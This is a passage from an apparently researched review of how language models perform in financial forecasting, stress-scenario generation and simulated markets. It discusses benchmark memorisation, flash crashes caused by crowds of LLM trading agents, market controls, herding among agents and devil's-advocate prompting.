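Gemini's high score could partly reflect memory, because most of the papers were probably in its training data. Lee, Yun and colleagues gave the models the setting, cause and outcome from 68 papers and asked them to identify each paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the title, at least one author and the journal for 78% of them, compared with an average of 23% for the commercial models. But Gemini was no more likely to predict a paper's finding correctly when it recognised the paper.

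The researchers also built a newer set of 101 pairs, in which the second paper appeared after 31 August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.2% on these, down from 90.6% on the original 415. Across all 19 models, average accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, and eight models improved.

Both declines are hard to interpret because the two sets differ in composition. The newer set includes papers from outside the eight journals, and its proportion of pairs with different findings may differ. A rise in that proportion from 30% to 36% would account for the whole average decline. Such a shift is unlikely to explain Gemini's decline, because Gemini scored about 95% on the original pairs whose findings agreed, and 89% of the newer pairs would need to have different findings to bring its score down to 82.2%. Losing the help of memory is a plausible cause, but with only 101 questions, Gemini's decline is barely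 larger than its margin of error of about 8 points.

The newer papers may not have been new to every model either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9 points lower on them, even though its training cutoff is January 2026.

The newer set is a reasonable test of new dates, and both sets test familiar effects in different settings. They rarely test a new mechanism, because a claim enters the dataset only after economists have identified the cause, measured its effect and written a paper about it. The description of the setting also tells the model which conditions the researchers considered important, which nobody can reliably do in the first week of a crisis.

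### Valid orders and wrong probabilities

In a simulated market, researchers know the right answer exactly, because they wrote the rules. *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (Chen and Glasserman, 2026) simulates a limit order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price that are waiting to be accepted. Traders can add an offer, cancel one, or trade immediately against the best offer on the other side.

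The main simulated market had only three possible prices and 756 possible order book states. At each step, the simulator picked one of the valid events at random with equal probability, so what happened next depended only on the current state of the book, not on its history.

Chen and Glasserman took a network of the kind used in language models and trained it from scratch on sequences of these events. Each sequence began with a starting book and a target book, and the model learned to write orders that led from one to the other. On new pairs of books, three versions of the model wrote fully valid sequences 95.5% to 99.4% of the time. One version found a shortest possible route in 90.6% of cases, although only 10.4% of its training sequences took a shortest route.

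The researchers tested whether the models kept track of the book by using pairs of different histories that ended in the same book. A model that tracks the book should accept the same continuations after both histories. Each model generated 30 continuations after the first history, and the researchers checked whether it still gave every step more than a 1% chance after the second. The models passed in only 42% to 61% of cases. The test is strict, since one rejected continuation means failure, but a simple table of how often each event had followed each book in the training data passed 99.9% of the time, so the data contained the information needed.

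The models' probabilities were also wrong. In one example, each of 20 valid events had a true probability of 5%. Two were cancellations at the highest price, which together had a 10% chance, but the model gave them 49%. In another, two histories led to the same book, but the model put the chance of a particular buy order at 27.8% after one and 0.2% after the other.

Typical errors were smaller. Chen and Glasserman measured them with the total variation distance,

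TV = ½ × the sum of |model's probability − true probability| over all events,

where 0 is a perfect forecast. In the two versions trained on random sequences, TV averaged 0.08 and 0.11 for the next event. For the next three events it was 0.21 and 0.28. Part of this error may come from the method, which averages the model's forecasts over 32 sampled target books. That cannot explain the difference between the two histories in the second example, because they shared the same targets.

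The models had also learned patterns that did not exist. In one version, a history with many buy orders lowered the forecast of further buying, as if the market tended to reverse.

This model differs greatly from a general-purpose language model. The main network had 86 million parameters and learned from order codes instead of text, although a version with 1.5 billion parameters gave similar results. The test situations came from the same simulator as the training data, so they involved none of the three kinds of novelty. The study is still relevant to invented crises because it shows that a model can follow every rule of a market and be wrong about what is likely to happen in it. Similarly, a scenario in which every step is possible may still misrepresent what is likely.

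A similar simulator could test how a model responds to a real regime change. After training the model, researchers could make cancellations much more common whenever the price falls, then count how many events the model needs before its forecasts adjust. Unlike with a historical crash, they would know the true probabilities throughout.

### Writing what might happen next

When a model has to imagine several possible futures, there is no true probability to compare its answers with. Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Strategic Market Insights with Large Language Models*, gave models 1,368 financial headlines published between September 2024 and April 2025. They chose models with release dates or knowledge cutoffs before that period. For each headline, a model wrote one development that would make things worse and one that would improve them. They called these forward counterfactuals,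 because they extend a current event instead of rewriting a past one.

A development had to pass two tests. For forward compatibility, it had to follow from the headline without contradicting it. For directionality, it had to be a substantial change that made economic sense, affected people beyond those directly involved and had financial consequences. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each development passed. They also measured how well GPT-2, an older model, could predict the wording, and counted more predictable text as better.

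With plain prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku led with an average of 64.5% on the two tests, while GPT-4o scored 57.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 44.9%. These scores are now dated, but the effect of adding a few examples to the prompt is of more lasting interest. In all five models, more of the developments then followed from the headline (forward compatibility), but fewer described a meaningful change (directionality). Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 55% to 78% on the first measure and fell from 74% to 48% on the second. That is a poor trade-off for a stress test, since a risk manager gains little from a mild continuation of today's news.

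GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested. It placed fourth of the five models with plain prompts, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. Independent human annotators agreed with it on 89.6% of forward-compatibility decisions and 81.4% of directionality decisions in a random sample of 500. This level of agreement is high enough to separate Claude from Llama, but probably not to separate the top two methods, both specialised, which scored 65.5% and 65.0%.

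The agreement figures are much weaker evidence of how well the judge handles unusual scenarios. Suppose 2% of the developments involve a new mechanism and the judge wrongly rejects all of them as implausible. Agreement with humans would drop by no more than two percentage points, yet the benchmark would penalise the answers that a stress tester wants. The measure of surprising wording could also lower those answers' scores. In late 2024, a model that predicted Nvidia's one-day fall after DeepSeek's release might well have failed the test of economic sense.

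Ong and colleagues did not score whether a development came true, since a risk that never materialises can still be worth preparing for. The headlines were more recent than the models' training data. The models were free to combine shocks in new ways, but the scoring did not reward them for doing so.

### From a written recession to a portfolio loss

A risk manager also needs to estimate the loss a scenario would cause. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) describes a system that does this for the G7 countries. The October 2026 version of the study mainly uses GPT-5.6 Luna, with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B for comparison.

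The system starts with the International Monetary Fund's projections of growth and inflation for 2027 and the central bank's current interest rate. It then adds one of 30 storylines, such as a cyberattack or a currency crisis that spreads from emerging markets. Some prompts also include data on similar countries, recent headlines or both. The model must describe a severe but coherent recession in the last quarter of 2027 and give figures for growth, inflation and the interest rate. It must also explain the cause and list the sectors at risk.

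In one scenario for Canada, losses on US corporate debt and technology shares spread through funds and banks. Growth falls to −3.8%, inflation to 1.4% and the interest rate to 1.25%. Relative to the baseline, these are shocks of −5.7, −0.7 and −1.0 percentage points.

A filter then removes scenarios as implausible if they have growth above 10% or below −10%, inflation above 20%, or an interest rate outside the range from −1% to 15%. These limits exclude some extremes that G7 countries have experienced. British inflation exceeded 20% in 1975, and the US central bank's interest rate rose above 15% in 1981. Such a filter is a reasonable way to catch typing errors and contradictions, but it also prevents the system from ever reporting a crisis of that kind.

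The remaining shocks pass into a factor model, which describes the returns on many assets through a few common movements. Soleimani extracted three factors from the daily returns of six funds, and they roughly track shares, gold and government bonds. The link from the economy to these factors is an assumption. Lower growth pushes the share factor down, higher inflation pushes the gold factor up, and higher interest rates push the bond factor down. A constant κ sets the scale:

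fall in shares = κ × growth shortfall.

The central value of κ is 3.5% for each percentage point, so Canada's shortfall of 5.7 points lowers shares by about 20%. The main test portfolio holds 60% US shares, 30% US government bonds and 10% gold, and would lose about 12% of its value from the fall in shares alone. That loss would be about 7% with κ at 2%, and about 17% with κ at 5%. The portfolio holds the same US assets whichever country is in recession, so a given set of shocks moves US shares by the same amount whether the shocks occur in Italy or the United States.

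Finally, the system simulates 20,000 possible quarters around the shifted average returns. It mixes correlations from calm and crisis periods, giving the crisis correlations more weight when the shocks are larger or the explanation sounds more alarming. It then calculates VaR and expected shortfall from the simulated losses.

For the main portfolio, historical data give a 95% VaR of 4.9% over a quarter and an expected shortfall of 9.1%. Under the GPT-5.6 Luna scenarios, the averages were about 19% and 22%. The scenario figures depend heavily on κ, which Soleimani could not estimate from data. An attempt with 43 quarters of US data gave a range of −0.24% to +0.12%, which includes zero but none of the values used in the study. Soleimani therefore describes the losses as conditional on the stated assumptions.

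The simulated losses also have an unusually thin tail. Expected shortfall is 1.86 times VaR in the historical data but only about 1.15 times in the scenarios. The system shifts the whole distribution towards larger losses, but the worst losses are not much larger than the other bad ones, which limits its use for studying tail events.

### Who decides how bad it gets

The filter removed only 2 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 840 scenarios, so the model rarely reached the filter's limits. The prompts already gave a range for the growth shortfall, and the model stayed near the middle of it despite being told not to. Soleimani then removed the ranges and reran all 840 prompts.

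| GPT-5.6 Luna | Range in the prompt | No range |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth shortfall (points) | 3.85 | 2.20 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 1.48 | 0.63 |
| Average VaR compared with history | 4.06 times | 3.36 times |
| Scenarios rejected | 2 | 0 |

When the model chose the severity itself, it wrote milder recessions that were much more alike, and it still labelled 95% of them "severe". This is fairly direct evidence that the model tends towards typical answers. However, the experiment used only one model, with its reasoning turned off, and a model that worked through the consequences of each shock might choose larger numbers. The experiment also cannot show which set of recessions is more realistic. Official stress tests prescribe the severity, so a bank could reasonably do the same and use the model only to write the story.

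A scenario's story and its numbers do not always match. Soleimani used a separate language model to score how alarming each explanation sounded, and the scores had a correlation of only −0.12 with growth. Nobody has checked the scoring model against economists' judgement, so the true link may be stronger. Still, a risk committee that approves a frightening narrative should look at the figures separately. Checking the arithmetic is also worthwhile, because in 90% of Llama's accepted scenarios at least one stated change differed by more than half a point from the change implied by the scenario's own figures, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna's always matched.

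Asking a language model to estimate VaR directly would avoid the assumed link between growth and share prices. Researchers could easily check the estimates in ordinary times by counting how often losses exceed them, but in a test on past dates, the model might again draw on outcomes it had memorized.

Soleimani's system can represent some new combinations. The ten scenarios with the highest expected shortfall all came from the emerging-markets storyline. In those scenarios, growth was 5.7 to 7.3 points below the baseline while inflation and interest rates rose, so shares and bonds lost value together, as they did in 2022.

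The calculated loss depends almost entirely on the figures for growth, inflation and the interest rate, so a new mechanism would have little effect of its own. The language model could explain that a fault in one AI model made trading agents at many banks sell at once, but an ordinary recession with the same figures and an equally alarming description would produce nearly the same loss. Soleimani also wrote all 30 storylines, so the model only had to develop shocks that a person had already thought of.

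## Simulated crashes with language-model traders

The trading tests described so far assumed that each agent was too small to move prices. But in a crash, selling lowers prices, which leads to more selling. Researchers can study this feedback by making language models the traders in a simulated market. The researchers choose the shock and compare each run with an otherwise identical run without agents.

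In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three current models trade a single holding, then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents trade the same way.

### How three models trade one holding

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each received 108 market snapshots three times each and had to reply every time with one order to buy, sell or hold. In every snapshot, the model owned 300 shares. The snapshots varied by company (three large US companies), price change over the last five minutes (nine values from −6% to +6%), and whether the shares had just been bought or were at a 3% loss. Half also included an alarming, unsourced headline about the company.

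With the headline present, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding, even if the price had been rising.

Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its holding was at a loss. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money. Luna could therefore start a crash but not deepen one, and DeepSeek could do both.

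Selling everything, almost every time, is harder to defend than selling something, which may be reasonable for a trader who cannot check a report and has to answer at once. The selling also persisted when the wording changed. Wang and Saxena repeated the test on DeepSeek and Luna with two other kinds of bad news, and with a prompt in which analysts summarise the situation and a risk manager urges caution. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of every 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. With the cautious prompt and no headline, they sold in only four or five of 27.

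### A market that the agents can move

In *To Trade or Not to Trade*, Emmanoulopoulos, Olby and colleagues (2025) tested agents on synthetic prices and news because they expected language models to cope badly with events that contradict their training data. Agents that received risk estimates from a mathematical model of prices earned higher Sharpe ratios than ordinary agents. But the synthetic prices matched the statistics of historical ones, and the test measured individual agents' profits, not the effect of many agents selling at once.

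In Wang and Saxena's market there is one share, always worth $100, which trades for an hour. Every second,

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise.

The price impact λ starts at $0.0004 per share and rises up to fivefold when the price has been volatile. Value traders, who know what the share is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, which is about how long the published system TradingAgents takes to decide. The agents do not all decide at the same moment. They buy, sell or hold with the probabilities measured in the snapshots, and an agent that sells puts all its shares into one order.

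Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks arrives:

- a false headline, which on its own lowers the price by 0.1%;
- an outside investor who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers it by 2.6%;
- an outside investor who sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowers it by 9.2%, about as much as in the crash of 6 May 2010.

A simple balance explains the last two figures. If someone sells q shares a second, the price falls until the value traders buy just as fast. The fall in dollars, d, then satisfies

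80 × d = q, so d = q / 80.

Selling 120,000 shares in 600 seconds is 200 a second, which gives a fall of $2.50. Selling 220,000 in 300 seconds is 733 a second, which gives $9.17. The price impact λ drops out because it mainly affects how quickly the price falls, not where it settles. This matches the simulations, in which doubling λ left the largest shock at 9.2%, while halving the number of value traders doubled it to 18.4%.

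### One headline and a few hundred sellers

Wang and Saxena counted a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash and ran each setting 50 times. After the false headline, the market rarely crashed when there were only 100 DeepSeek agents (2% of runs), but it did so in 30% of runs when there were 150 and in 92% when there were 200. With 300 or more agents, it crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

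The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, the same number that the first outside investor sells. The market absorbs the investor's sales, which are spread over ten minutes. The agents sell all their shares in four minutes, or 500 shares a second, and at that rate the balance gives a fall of $6.25. The rest of the fall comes from the rising price impact and from chance, because orders sometimes arrive in clumps.

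With 200 agents, the same calculation gives a fall of only about 3%, so those crashes depend on clumping. The clumps even out in markets two to ten times as deep, with proportionally more agents. In those markets, the equivalent of 200 agents caused a crash in at most 24% of runs, but the equivalent of 300 still caused one in at least 96%, so 300 is the more dependable threshold.

To check whether the crashes depended on using a table of probabilities, Wang and Saxena had Luna make each decision in the ten minutes after the headline, given the prices that its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same number as with the table, and in all 5 runs with 400.

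### Why faster agents deepen a crash

The other two shocks involve no false news. DeepSeek agents sell because the price has fallen and they are losing money. With 400 of them, the 2.6% fall deepened to 6.7% and the 9.2% fall to 17.3%. With 400 Gemini agents, the larger fall deepened only to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect on it.

Faster decisions made the crash much worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the larger fall reached 35.9%. A single quick agent benefits by selling before the price drops further, but when every agent is quick, the same number of shares reaches the market in a quarter of the time, and the value traders cannot buy any faster than before.

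The balance also shows how much of this is arithmetic. Suppose that all N agents sell within one decision cycle of c seconds while the outside investor is still selling. Then

d = (733 + 300 × N / c) / 80.

| DeepSeek agents and decision cycle | Fall from the formula | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 200 agents, 240 seconds | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| 400 agents, 240 seconds | 15.4% | 17.3% |
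| 800 agents, 240 seconds | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| 400 agents, 120 seconds | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 400 agents, 60 seconds | 34.2% | 35.9% |

The formula applies to any crowd that sells everything within one cycle, so a crowd of simple programs with that rule would do the same damage. The models' measured behaviour matters because DeepSeek comes close to following such a rule, although nobody programmed it to.

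That measurement uses nine answers for each market state. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. The results for Gemini on the smaller shock varied much more. With 800 agents, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Halting the agents and selling their shares

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that operate outside the language model. One requires a second source before an agent may act on a headline. Another stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of its holding. The third freezes all new orders for ten minutes after an abnormally sharp fall within a minute.

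| Average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents | False headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agent halts after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking sources has no effect when agents react to prices. It also has to work for nearly all agents. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. The loss limit acts a little late after a headline, because agents sell before they have lost anything. The freeze helps in all three cases.

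A conventional stop-loss order, which sells a holding once its price drops to a set level, had the opposite effect. At the same 3% threshold, it turned 400 of 450 shocks into crashes that cut the price by more than half. The first forced sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' orders, and those sales triggered more. Stop-loss orders also skip the language model's four-minute delay. If 400 agents sold all 120,000 shares in the same second, the price would fall by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48, even with price impact at its calm-market level.

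A stop-loss usually limits the loss on one small holding, but it fails here because everyone has the same instruction and there are too few buyers. A halt leaves the investor holding the shares, which is safe in this market because the price always returns to $100. Wang and Saxena therefore also tested a case in which the share's underlying value fell 8%. Without controls, 400 agents drove the price roughly another 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price finished within 0.1% of the new value. The experiment did not include a long decline, in which an investor would do well to sell early.

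The freeze also halts trading unnecessarily on quiet days. At the standard threshold, it halted 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times per calm hour, because their own trades moved the price enough to trigger it. A looser threshold reduced this to 1.5 halts per hour.

US exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares when the price stays at the edge of a 5% band for 15 seconds. None of 300 headline runs triggered this rule. The band follows the average price of the past five minutes, and the agents took four minutes to sell, so the band moved down with the price.

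### A hoax that one model remembered

Wang and Saxena also showed the models four false reports that had moved real markets. The oldest, a fake company press release from 2000, led all three models to sell everything. Another was a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, which briefly erased $136 billion of market value.

When the tweet referred to Barack Obama only as "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. When the tweet used his name, with no other change, Gemini sold in only 28%, and 98 of the 116 replies in which it didn't sell mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax.

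Gemini had apparently recognised the event without judging whether the claim was credible, since the claim was the same in both versions. A model can "forecast" the 2008 crisis from memory in the same way. Obama's name may also have helped because he left office in 2017, so a report that treats him as president is plainly out of date. Either way, Gemini's caution disappeared when the researchers removed a clue that a new false report would lack. A safety test that used only the original tweet would have rated Gemini far too highly.

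Luna did better on this item. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the altered tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the news needed confirmation. The altered tweet had no effect in a market of Luna agents. But Luna sold in every case after the fake press release, so its caution depended on the kind of report.

### The controls that published agents leave out

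The experiment grew out of a review of 15 trading agents from academic papers. Wang and Saxena's framework, FARSIGHT, gives each design four ratings, for noticing the warning signs of a crash, reacting quickly, limiting losses and recovering afterwards. None of the 60 ratings was the highest possible, and 39 were the lowest. No paper described a way to stop trading without first waiting for the language model. A low rating means the paper does not describe a control, so a running system might still have one.

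Seven of the 15 had released their code, which the researchers audited. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled each feature in three separate runs, and the researchers resolved disagreements by checking the source lines. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. Some papers described protections that the released code lacked. QuantAgent's code had neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss described in its paper. FinMem, one of the agents that did badly in longer backtests, has a risk-averse mode, but it is inactive in the released version.

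One weakness of the audit is that Claude had seen the researchers' ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its labels. A more important one is that none of the seven programs could place an order with a broker. A firm that connected one to a real account would have to add that ability, and rules in the US and the EU already require limits on automated orders. The audit is good evidence about what a hobbyist would get by downloading one of these agents, but it reveals little about the systems banks use.

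### How alike the decisions are

The agents in a simulation usually all use the same model and prompt. Apte's *Do LLM Trading Agents Herd?* (2026), which Wang and Saxena summarise, tested agents in a simulated market under stress and found that shared prompts make their actions more alike. How much a real population of agents would vary depends on the models, prompts and information they use.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between the forecast errors of agents running on the same model. By the formula given earlier for correlated decisions, the average of ten equally good forecasters with that correlation has 0.70 + 0.30 / 10 = 0.73 of the error variance of a single forecaster. The ten are therefore equivalent to 1 / 0.73, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. However many agents are added, the equivalent stays below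 1 / 0.70, or about 1.43.

The study traced much of this similarity to preference optimisation, the training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer people liked. In one family of models, the correlation was higher after this stage, by 0.24 for the smaller version and 0.28 for the larger. This supports the earlier argument that training a model to be agreeable narrows its range of responses.

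Using models from different companies diversifies trading less than one might hope. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, one model's trading behaviour had a variance of 0.021, excluding its response to mispricing. Averaging over an unlimited number of models would reduce that only to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging over two independent traders. Whether two models came from the same company did not significantly predict how alike they were.

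Shared documents have a similar effect. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* gave trading agents the same market data but varied how many background documents they shared. Sharing documents led the agents to herd, even though they never communicated.

In Wang and Saxena's market, giving the agents five investor personalities instead of one raised the number needed for a crash. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the market crashed after the headline in 4% of runs, down from about 92%. With 400 agents, it still crashed every time. However, Luna agents would sell on falling prices when their prompt described a momentum trader, so a population of them that had been harmless in the larger price shock now deepened it from 9.2% to 12.7%.

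### When language-model traders calm a market

Other simulations suggest the opposite. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* put language models in a market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. When every trader was a language model, the average gap was between $1.33 and $2.10.

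The agents in that study received an estimate of the share's value, while those in Wang and Saxena's market saw only prices, their own holding and perhaps a headline. An agent that knows the value can see that a falling share has become cheap, but one that sees only the fall may take it as a reason to sell. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. In a new kind of crisis, traders lack a reliable estimate of value.

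Another test in the study supports this reading. The researchers gave every agent market commentary claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and value rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so some of the damage may reflect obedience rather than poor judgement.

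*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic experiments on herding, in which people ignore their own information and copy earlier traders, with language models. The models relied mainly on their own information and herded less than people. They made rational decisions 56% to 92% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human participants. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

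This is consistent with the simulated crashes, because traders can all sell at the same time without copying each other. In the herding experiments, each participant had different information, so relying on it led to different decisions. When 400 agents read the same headline, relying on their own information leads them all to sell. Models also readily copy some opinions. *Fin-Bias*, one of the studies that Ren and colleagues review, found that they repeat analysts' ratings that appear in the prompt.

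Experiments on whether language-model traders create bubbles give mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), markets made up only of language models priced assets near their true value and produced only small bubbles, though the agents' strategies varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that agents expected recent price trends to continue and reproduced several well-known patterns from bubble experiments with people. These agents also showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning investments and keep losing ones. DeepSeek did nearly the reverse when it sold losing shares in a falling market. How a model treats losses therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

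Published laboratory experiments have another drawback as a test of how models handle novel events. Economists have run and described the main bubble experiment since the 1980s, so a model may price the asset correctly because it has read the correct answer.

More capable models did not reliably make markets work better. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested three language models as buyers and sellers posting offers in a double auction, a market where human traders quickly settle near the efficient price. The smallest model came closest to that price.

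### From one simulated share to a real exchange

Wang and Saxena's agent counts apply to a thinly traded share, whose price falls 2.6% when about $12 million of stock is sold over ten minutes. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to follow the same model and each hold $30,000 of the same share, or $45 million in total. If the same scaling held in a market 100 times as deep as the original, a crash would take about 30,000 agents holding a total of $900 million in one company.

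Varying the agents' holdings widely around an average of 300 shares made little difference, and the headline still crashed the market in every run with 200 or 400 agents. Timing mattered much more. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented every crash with 200 agents, but none with 400. Both changes make a crash harder to cause. They also make the simulation more realistic, because professional traders routinely split large orders and real agents don't share a clock.

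A market with a single share leaves out some effects that would soften a crash and others that could worsen it. Real investors can compare a falling company with its competitors and buy it when it looks cheap, which would soften the fall. They may also have borrowed money, so a loss on one share can force them to sell others. The simulated value traders know that the share is worth $100 and keep buying however far it falls. In a real crisis with a new mechanism, such buyers may be unsure of the share's value and stop buying.

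The agents are also much simpler than many real ones, and they cannot look up whether a report is true. Luna often wrote that the news needed confirmation. A search tool might have helped it, but only after someone had confirmed or denied the story.

Real accounts would also differ in how much they contribute to a crash. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied TwinMarket, a simulated share market that can run up to 1,000 agents. They replaced combinations of the agents' actions with safe ones, reran the simulation and calculated how much each action added to the final risk. A few agents with short-term strategies accounted for most of the extreme volatility, and most of the risk built up just before the event. If real markets work like that, halting a few accounts could prevent a crash. In Wang and Saxena's market, the agents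 are nearly interchangeable, so a control has to cover most of them.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) provides live data on 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026, all using the same model, Qwen3-235B. The system called the model 7.5 million times, or about once every 14 minutes per account, an interval three and a half times as long as the simulated cycle. Although the agents shared a model, users could adjust their settings and write their own strategies, a source of variety that most of the simulated crowds lacked. *Project Logos*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is another simulation, designed to compare language-model agents with rule-based ones under stress.

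Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied a market-wide measure of herding to live trading by such agents. A standard measure compares the share of traders who are buying with the usual share:

herding = |share buying − usual share buying| − the difference expected by chance.

If half of the active agents are normally buyers and only 10% are buyers after a piece of news, the first term is 0.40. A high score would show that the agents traded in the same direction, but not that they were wrong to. To estimate the effect on the price, a researcher would also need to know how many shares they sold, how quickly they sold them, and how many buyers were waiting.

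## Devil's-advocate prompts and what they do to a model's confidence

A devil's-advocate prompt instructs a model to argue against a conclusion or its assumptions. The user can give it to the model that made the forecast or to a different one. The prompt is an easy way to bring out relevant information that the forecast left out. For example, a forecast may assume that bonds will rise when shares fall, although the model's training data very probably covered the 1970s, when the two often fell together. The prompt is only useful if it produces more frequent or stronger objections to wrong answers than to right ones.

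### Four ways to ask for an objection

In the simplest version, the user asks for the best argument that a loss estimate is too low. Asking the model to argue against each assumption takes more work, because the model first has to list what the estimate depends on. In a premortem, the user tells the model that the forecast has already failed and asks why, so the model can't reply that the forecast looks sound. The user can also give the critic's role to a second model, as some investment systems do.

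Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, propose seven devil's-advocate prompts for systems that explain the decisions of other AI models. One asks for rival explanations, and another asks what small change in the inputs would reverse the decision. They did not test any of the prompts. They also warn that users may dislike the result, citing a study in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on AI.

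The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. In the 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis recommended a similar role for committees to guard against groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to agree too early. Gary Klein, another psychologist, later popularised the premortem.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. The assigned critics sometimes led others to think up further support for the view they already held. Still, Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

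One plausible reason for Nemeth's result is that a person who really disagrees has often noticed something the others missed, so the disagreement is itself evidence. An assigned critic would object whether or not they had noticed anything, as would a language model that follows an instruction to object.

### A prompt for the 60/40 portfolio

The earlier estimate of a 10% loss on the 60/40 portfolio is right only if bonds rise by 5%, which the model may not have mentioned. A constructed prompt could bring the assumption out:

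> You estimated that this portfolio would lose 10% if shares fell by 20%. What did you assume about bonds? Name one cause of the fall in shares that would make this assumption true and one that would make it false. Recalculate the loss for each cause. Say which cause the attached data support, or say that the data are not enough to tell. Keep your estimate if you find no reason to change it.

A good reply would replace the single figure with two estimates, a loss of 10% in a recession with falling interest rates and a loss of 18% if a surge in inflation pushes bonds down by 15%. If the attached data show inflation rising quickly, the main estimate should move towards 18%.

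The user can check the prompt by running it once with recession data and once with inflation data. If the estimate rises by the same amount both times, the prompt has only made the model more pessimistic.

This prompt gives the model a large hint by mentioning bonds. A more general prompt would ask which assumptions matter most. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that models answer this question poorly. They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. They collected repeated forecasts for 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus events, compared them in pairs to find the cruxes, and asked models to predict the cruxes in advance.

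The researchers grouped similar cruxes to compare the predicted ones with the actual ones. For the basketball games, only 13% of the groups contained both a predicted and an actual crux, compared with 39% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 40% and 71%, although the model making the predictions had not seen the search results behind the forecasts. Most of the models were small. Asking for more specific cruxes did not raise the overlap.

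Comparing many forecasts is a better way to find cruxes, but it cannot reveal an assumption they all share. If every run assumes that bonds will rise, bonds never appear as a point of disagreement. A person may therefore have to identify the most dangerous assumption.

### When an objection is informative

Let e be the chance that a forecast is wrong before anyone criticises it. If the critic objects to a share h of wrong forecasts and a share f of right ones, then

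P(wrong | objection) = e × h / [e × h + (1 − e) × f].

The ratio of h to f determines how much an objection should change the user's mind. The table starts from a 20% chance of error.

| Critic objects to | How often it objects | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of wrong and 60% of right forecasts | 66% | 27% | 6% |
| 80% of wrong and 10% of right forecasts | 24% | 67% | 5% |

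The critic in the first row catches more errors, but its objections are weak evidence of an error because it also objects to most good forecasts. Its approval is fairly strong evidence that a forecast is good, though it approves only a third of forecasts.

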